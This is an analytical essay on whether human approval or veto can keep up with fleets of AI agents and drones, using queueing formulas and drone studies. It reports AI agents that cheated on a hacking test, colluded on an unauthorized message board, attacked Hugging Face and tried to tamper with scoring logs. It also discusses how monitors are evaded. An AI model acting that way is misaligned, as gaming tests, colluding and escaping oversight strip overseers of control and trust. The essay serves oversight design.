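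Interruptions also lower the fan-out. Suppose the one-hour agent stops three times to ask a question, and each question takes the developer two minutes to answer, including the time to remember what the agent was doing. Her interaction time rises from 10 minutes to 16, and the fan-out falls from seven to just under five.

A finished coding agent can usually wait for review with little harm, whereas a waiting drone uses up fuel. A developer who has ten agents but time to review only seven can therefore leave three waiting without any of them failing. But the ten agents then produce no more reviewed work than seven would, and if her manager counts merged code, she has a reason to merge with less review.

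The formula gives her a higher fan-out for doing so. In the Python experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognized the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. These times include instructing the agent and, in the longer cases, fixing the code, so they only roughly approximate interaction time. If each agent runs alone for half an hour, the longer time gives a fan-out of just under four and the shorter one about six.

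## Can one person's veto keep up with a fleet that acts in seconds?

An interceptor aimed at an incoming missile can't wait for a reviewer the way finished code can. Designers of fast systems therefore often choose veto mode, in which the system acts unless a person stops it in time. Whether the person can do so depends on how many actions come up, how long each takes to judge, and how long the veto window is.

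### Approval and veto with two or four drones

In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared approval, veto and manual control for people supervising up to four simulated drones. Cummings and Mitchell report that approval gave the best situation awareness and performance. Cummings and colleagues add in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* that people trusted the system less as the number of drones rose, and more when they took an active part in decisions.

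A follow-up study found almost no difference between the modes, although that review lists it as having the same result as the earlier study. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues published the follow-up in *HPSAA II (Human Performance, Situation Awareness and Automation) Technology Conference*, the 2004 proceedings edited by Vincenzi. Sixteen people each supervised two or four drones in 16-minute sessions, while software marked targets in the drones' photographs and proposed new routes. In veto mode, the software went ahead by itself after 40 seconds for a photograph and 15 seconds for a route. One group's software was right 75 per cent of the time, and the other's was almost always right.

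People took longer over each task with four drones than with two, and made more errors with the less reliable software. It made little difference whether the software needed their approval or only gave them a chance to veto, because they rarely let the countdown run out. They took about 12 seconds over a photograph in both modes, so in practice the veto condition worked like the approval condition.

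Ruff and colleagues then ran a second study with 16 people, always with four drones, and added shorter windows of 15 seconds for photographs and 10 for routes. The software processed 1 per cent of the photographs by itself with the longer windows and 12.4 per cent with the shorter ones. A session had 66 photographs, so the software handled about eight alone with the shorter windows, up from fewer than one. If it was right 75 per cent of the time, it would have got about two of the eight wrong.

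With the short window, people also rated veto mode as more demanding than with the long window, and they answered faster than in any other condition. Ruff and colleagues had expected veto mode to reduce workload. They suggest that people felt pressed to hurry because a slow answer could let a mistake through.

The participants averaged 11.7 seconds for a photograph and 7.2 for a route, which would fill nearly 15 of the 16 minutes if the photographs and routes never overlapped. They also had to respond to warning lights and unidentified aircraft. Ruff and colleagues thought people might leave more to the software in longer sessions, as their vigilance faded.

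### Approving without checking

Approval mode requires the operator to approve the software's plan, but it can't ensure that she checks the plan first. Dunlap and colleagues (2006) tested teams of four, six and eight simulated armed drones in increasingly complex surroundings, and limited their final design to four drones. According to Cummings and colleagues, operators in that study could reject the software's plan or submit their own, but came to accept it automatically.

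A log of Dunlap's experiment would show a human decision for each plan, including the plans nobody had examined. This matters for every calculation of whether an operator can keep up.

### Why a veto helped with strike drones

In the four-drone experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, the people with a veto had the highest average score. Their software's task was easier than that of the software in Ruff's studies, which had to determine whether a shape in a photograph was a target. The strike software only carried out attacks already in the plan, firing when a drone was armed, over its assigned target and within the scheduled time.

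The strike mission also had a slower pace than Ruff's task. Ruff's participants had 82 photographs and routes to judge in 16 minutes, or about five a minute. The strike mission had 19 targets, and the software announced both arming and firing, which makes at most 38 announcements in 30 minutes, or about 1.3 a minute. Participants had up to 30 seconds to cancel each action.

Cummings and Mitchell also did not test a true approval condition. They likened their "active" version to approval mode, but that version suggested schedule changes and left participants to arm and fire the weapons themselves. Participants did badly with it mainly because they kept asking for delays. The experiment therefore shows that a veto over routine steps can work better than distracting advice, but not that a veto works better than approval.

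Even so, Cummings and Mitchell doubted that a veto was suitable for releasing weapons, because they suspected automation bias. They thought it might suit lower-stakes missions, such as reconnaissance.

In Iraq in 2003, crews of the Patriot air-defence system had about 15 seconds to veto a launch, and the system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The displays were confusing and often wrong, and the operators said they had too little training, so more time alone might not have saved the aircraft.

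### The chance that an action runs unchecked

The queue model used for waiting times also gives the chance that an operator will be too late. Let m be the number of decisions she can make per minute, a the number of requests that arrive per minute, and W the veto window in minutes. In that model, the average time from request to answer is 1 / (m − a) minutes. The times follow an exponential distribution, in which the chance of taking longer than some time t is e^(−t / average). Putting the window in place of t gives:

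chance that an action runs unchecked = e^(−(m − a)W)

Suppose an operator can make two decisions a minute on average, one request arrives every minute on average, and each action runs after 30 seconds unless she vetoes it. The chance that an action runs before she has finished judging it is e^(−(2 − 1) × 0.5), or about 61 per cent, even though she is busy only half the time.

Queueing causes part of the delay, but a shorter queue would not solve the problem. In the model, decisions take 30 seconds on average and vary a lot, so 37 per cent take longer than that even if the operator starts at once. If every decision took exactly 30 seconds, she would finish just in time only for requests that arrived while she was free, which is half of them.

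The formula assumes that requests arrive at random, that she has no other work, and that she handles them strictly in order. It also assumes that she works through every request, including those whose window has closed. Reviewing an action that has already run may let her undo it, but it takes time from actions she could still stop. If she instead drops each request as soon as it expires, the chance becomes:

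(m − a)E / (m − aE), where E = e^(−(m − a)W)

The table uses two decisions a minute and a 30-second window.

| Requests per minute | Runs unchecked if she works through everything | Runs unchecked if she drops expired requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 39% | 37% |
| 1 | 61% | 44% |
| 1.8 | 90% | 49% |
| 3 | Nearly all, once a backlog builds up | 56% |
| 100 | Nearly all | 98% |

Dropping expired requests helps most when she is busy. The figures in the last column are optimistic, though, because the model doesn't count the time lost on half-finished decisions. A real operator who started on a request with three seconds left would usually waste those seconds.

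The last row shows a fleet of 100 agents that each act once a minute. She can make two decisions a minute, so she can check at most 2 per cent of the actions, regardless of the length of the window or the order in which she checks them. If she cut each decision to five seconds, she could check 12 per cent.

A designer can also turn the first formula around to find how many requests an operator can take. If p is the share of actions that may run unchecked, then:

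largest number of requests per minute = m − ln(1/p) / W

If at most 5 per cent of requests may go unchecked, an operator who makes two decisions a minute can take one request a minute with a three-minute window. With a 30-second window, the formula gives −4 requests a minute, so no rate is low enough. Even if requests are very rare, the window has to be about three times as long as an average decision to meet the limit.

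Ruff's second study allows a rough test of the model. If the recorded times ran from the arrival of a photograph to the answer, the model predicts that about 28 per cent of photographs would run out of time with the 15-second window and about 3 per cent with the 40-second one. The actual figures were 12.4 and 1 per cent. The model probably overestimated them because the participants' times varied less than it assumes and because they hurried. It may still overestimate the quality of the checks, because it counts a hurried glance the same as a careful look.

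### How much time a defender has

In air defence, physics sets the window:

time to decide = distance at detection / speed − time the interceptor needs

Suppose a defender detects an attack drone 3 kilometres away, flying at 50 metres a second, and an interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach it. The drone arrives in 60 seconds, so the operator has 40 seconds to decide. If she instead faces a missile detected 50 kilometres away, flying at 1,000 metres a second, and the interceptor needs 35 seconds, she has 15 seconds, the same as the Patriot crews.

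If one drone a minute needs a decision and she makes two decisions a minute, she will miss the 40-second window for 51 per cent of them in either mode. In veto mode, the system shoots at all of those without a check, and one might be a friendly aircraft. In approval mode, it shoots at none of them, and some hit their targets.

Attackers can also choose when to strike. If 20 drones appear at once, the operator has 40 seconds to judge all of them, and in that time she can judge one or perhaps two. An enemy who knew this could send cheap decoys ahead of the real attack to use up her attention.

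A faster sensor or a longer detection range helps more than one might expect. If the same drone were detected at 9 kilometres, she would have 160 seconds, and the share of decisions she could not make in time would fall from 51 to 7 per cent.

### Seven hundred attackers

Attacks on computer networks have no fixed duration, and a large one can last for days. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

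OpenAI had kept the agents in separate, closed-off computing environments while they took a test of hacking ability. According to Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood Research, the agents found a way to cheat within four hours. From 7 to 13 July, about 1,200 of them used an unauthorized message board to help one another cheat. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this, and 700 agents joined it.

The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had previously thought only one or two agents were involved, and that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. These accounts all rest on the same investigation, so they don't confirm one another.

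One person could check very little of what a large fleet does. Suppose a defender needs 30 seconds to judge each suspicious event. If 700 agents each caused one event every six hours, judging them would take nearly all her time, even if she never slept. At the same speed, a supervisor at OpenAI would need about 580 hours, or 73 eight-hour shifts, to read the 70,000 messages and files, which the agents posted at about seven a minute, day and night.

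However, a defender may need to make far fewer decisions than there are attackers. If all 700 agents got in through the same stolen password, she could shut them all out with one decision, by cancelling the password. She would first have to realize that hundreds of separate events were one attack. A system that asked her to approve or veto each blocked connection would give her many small decisions and little help in seeing this.

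### What two checks a minute are worth

Richard and colleagues argue that having a person nominally in the loop is not enough for oversight. In one scenario, a military system keeps reassigning tasks as the condition of its units changes. The software's output determines how many items each officer must monitor, and officers have the least time to intervene when the fighting is busiest. Once officers approve almost everything, "the system effectively assumes decision-making authority". The researchers want armed forces to record how often operators reject a recommendation, and why.

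One person's veto is unreliable where each action matters. If a fleet takes 100 actions every minute and the operator can check two, she has at best a 2 per cent chance of checking a single disastrous action.

Two checks a minute can still reveal a common fault. Suppose the software misidentifies one target in ten, and the operator checks a random sample and recognizes every error she sees. After ten minutes and 20 checks, she has an 88 per cent chance of having found at least one error. By then the fleet has acted 1,000 times and made about 100 mistakes. If the fault affected only one action in 1,000, she would need more than eight hours on average to find an error, and the fleet would make about 50 mistakes in that time.

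In this arrangement, the operator rarely prevents the mistakes she finds. She can use her checks to decide whether to keep the fleet running, which is useful when most mistakes are minor or can be undone, but much less useful when each mistake could kill someone.

### Vetoing plans

An operator can also judge a plan that covers many actions. FlightGlobal's *Simulations suggest that armed autonomous unmanned rotorcraft can co-operate effectively* describes a project in which the commander in a manned helicopter had a set time to review a plan from the unmanned aircraft, "or it is implicitly approved". The designers expected the pilot to be busy and didn't want the unmanned aircraft to hover while waiting. The unmanned aircraft also coordinated with the manned one to put urgent alerts ahead of less important messages, and a vest used touch to show the pilot which aircraft had an alert and how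 important it was.

Suppose the 100 agents work in five groups of 20, and each group needs a new plan every ten minutes. One plan then arrives every two minutes and covers 200 actions. If the operator takes a minute on average to review a plan and has five minutes before it takes effect, about 8 per cent of plans start unreviewed. That is far better than checking only 2 per cent of single actions, but 200 actions go ahead unchecked each time she misses a plan.

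At a minute per plan, the operator has 0.3 seconds for each action, so she can judge only the general idea. If she needs two minutes to understand a plan properly, she is busy all the time and the backlog grows. As with code review, grouping actions into plans helps only if she can judge a plan much faster than she could judge its actions one by one.

A plan can also become wrong after the operator accepts it but before the fleet carries it out. The strike-drone participants who hit withdrawn targets were following plans that had been correct until the orders changed. Shorter plans reduce this risk but arrive more often. If each plan covered five minutes instead of ten, she would get one every minute, and reviewing them at a minute each would take all her time.

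### Writing the rules in advance

A commander can decide beforehand which actions the fleet must never take. Foster (2026) argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that the most important limits should be enforced outside the agent, by a small separate mechanism that blocks a forbidden action whatever the agent proposes. Showing that a small mechanism works is easier than predicting everything an AI agent might try. For example, such a mechanism could stop a launcher from firing into a corridor reserved for airliners.

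Such a mechanism can check all 100 actions a minute, and a person can spend a week writing the rule. But it checks only what the rule covers. In the strike-drone experiment, the software's conditions for firing did not include the commander's latest message, so the software could still attack a withdrawn target unless the participant stepped in.

Rules also depend on the information they use. A rule against firing on friendly aircraft does not protect a friendly aircraft that the system has labelled as a missile. If a rule is wrong, the fleet can apply it to 6,000 actions in an hour.

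### Keeping people for irreversible actions

Many proposals save human attention for actions that can't be undone. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) suggest letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions. People would still review actions that are irreversible, high-impact or unfamiliar to the system, or that affect the outside world. Foster wants the software services that agents use to mark which actions can be undone, and wants agents to give a stronger justification for those that can't.

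Suppose one action in 100 is irreversible, and only those go to the operator. The fleet of 100 agents then sends her one request a minute instead of 100. With a 30-second veto window, this is the same as the original example, in which 61 per cent run unchecked. Even with 99 per cent of the requests removed, the window is too short for the decisions that remain.

Approval mode would be better here because the operator would see every irreversible action before it ran. Each action would wait about a minute on average, which would be a minor delay for deleting a database or making a large payment. Firing an interceptor is also irreversible, but it can't wait, so approval mode helps least in the kind of defence where people most want a human decision.

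The veto also depends on the software labelling actions correctly. If it wrongly marks 5 per cent of the irreversible actions as reversible, three an hour run without approval. Actions that are reversible one at a time can also cause lasting harm together. A security program can unlock a customer's account after locking it by mistake, but if it locks every account at a hospital overnight, unlocking them in the morning doesn't undo the harm to patients.

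### Stopping the whole fleet

Like a group command, an order to stop takes the same effort for ten agents or a thousand. Reid and colleagues say that reviewers need the authority to stop an agent, pause the work, take away its access to tools, and reverse actions it has prepared but not completed. Otherwise they can approve actions but have no real way to intervene.

The harm before a stop depends on how quickly somebody notices:

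actions before the stop = actions per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to decide)

If 100 agents each act once a minute, and the operator takes four minutes to notice a fault and half a minute to decide on a veto, the fleet takes 450 actions before she stops it. Halving her decision time would prevent only 25 of those actions, while halving the time she takes to notice the fault would prevent 200.

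A shutdown order may not reach every agent. Reid and colleagues describe a supervising agent that shuts down while the agents it launched keep running unseen. They recommend that a shutdown pass automatically to every agent further down the chain, that agents expire after a set time, and that operators limit how many can run at once.

Stopping a defensive system leaves people or computers undefended. If an operator reacted to three false alarms a day by shutting the system down for ten minutes each time, attackers would have half an hour a day to strike. They might also learn to set off the alarms themselves. An operator can also stop only her own agents. In the July attack, Hugging Face could close its own systems but had no way to stop OpenAI's.

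### Slowing the fleet to a person's pace

Reid and colleagues also suggest setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and tracking measures such as how long requests have waited, how long reviewers spend on each and how often they reject them. If the load exceeds the maximum, the system should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

One person's veto can keep up if the organization controls the agents and limits how often they send requests. A reviewer who can handle at most one request a minute can check requests from 100 agents if each sends one every 100 minutes. If every action needed a check and each agent acted once a minute, the organization would need 100 such reviewers, one per agent, which would remove any saving in staff.

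A defender can delay her own system to give herself time to think, but an attacking drone keeps coming in the meantime. The defence has to gain time some other way, such as by detecting the drone further out. In a computer network, it can sometimes gain time by isolating a suspicious machine first and letting a person decide later whether to reconnect it. This works because isolation is easy to reverse and causes little disruption if the machine turns out to be harmless.

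### Monitors that choose what the operator sees

Foster describes supervising many agents as a problem of dividing scarce attention. A person may be able to supervise one agent in detail but not hundreds, so a system needs rules for when an agent should stop and ask a person. Automated supervisors may also have to help. He notes that this raises the question of how a less capable supervisor, human or machine, can oversee a more capable system.

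Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 90 per cent of the harmful actions and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. With 100 actions a minute, it flags about 1.1 a minute, which the operator can handle. But if flagged actions go ahead after 30 seconds unless she objects, she judges only about 37 per cent of them in time. She therefore judges about a third of all harmful actions before they run, even though the monitor flags 90 per cent of them.

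If flagged actions wait for her instead, she sees 90 per cent of the harmful actions, but the monitor still misses about one every 100 minutes. Only one flag in 12 is a real problem, so she may get used to dismissing flags, much as clinicians dismissed nearly all their drug warnings.

The 90 per cent is also an average, and attackers would look for the other 10 per cent. Greenblatt reports that the agents in the Hugging Face incident spent days trying to trick the program that scored their test, and that they tried to tamper with its logs. A monitor that reads logs would be open to the same attack. Reid and colleagues also warn that when one AI model judges another, both may make the same mistakes.

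Reid and colleagues suggest measuring how well the monitor and the operator work together by adding known faults to the stream of requests and counting how many the reviewers catch. They also suggest having people judge past cases with plenty of time and comparing the results with what reviewers catch at their normal pace. An air-defence unit could do the same in a simulator by hiding a few friendly aircraft among the incoming missiles and giving the crew 15 seconds for each. The results would include friendly aircraft that the crew looked at and shot down anyway, which the veto-window formula counts as checked.
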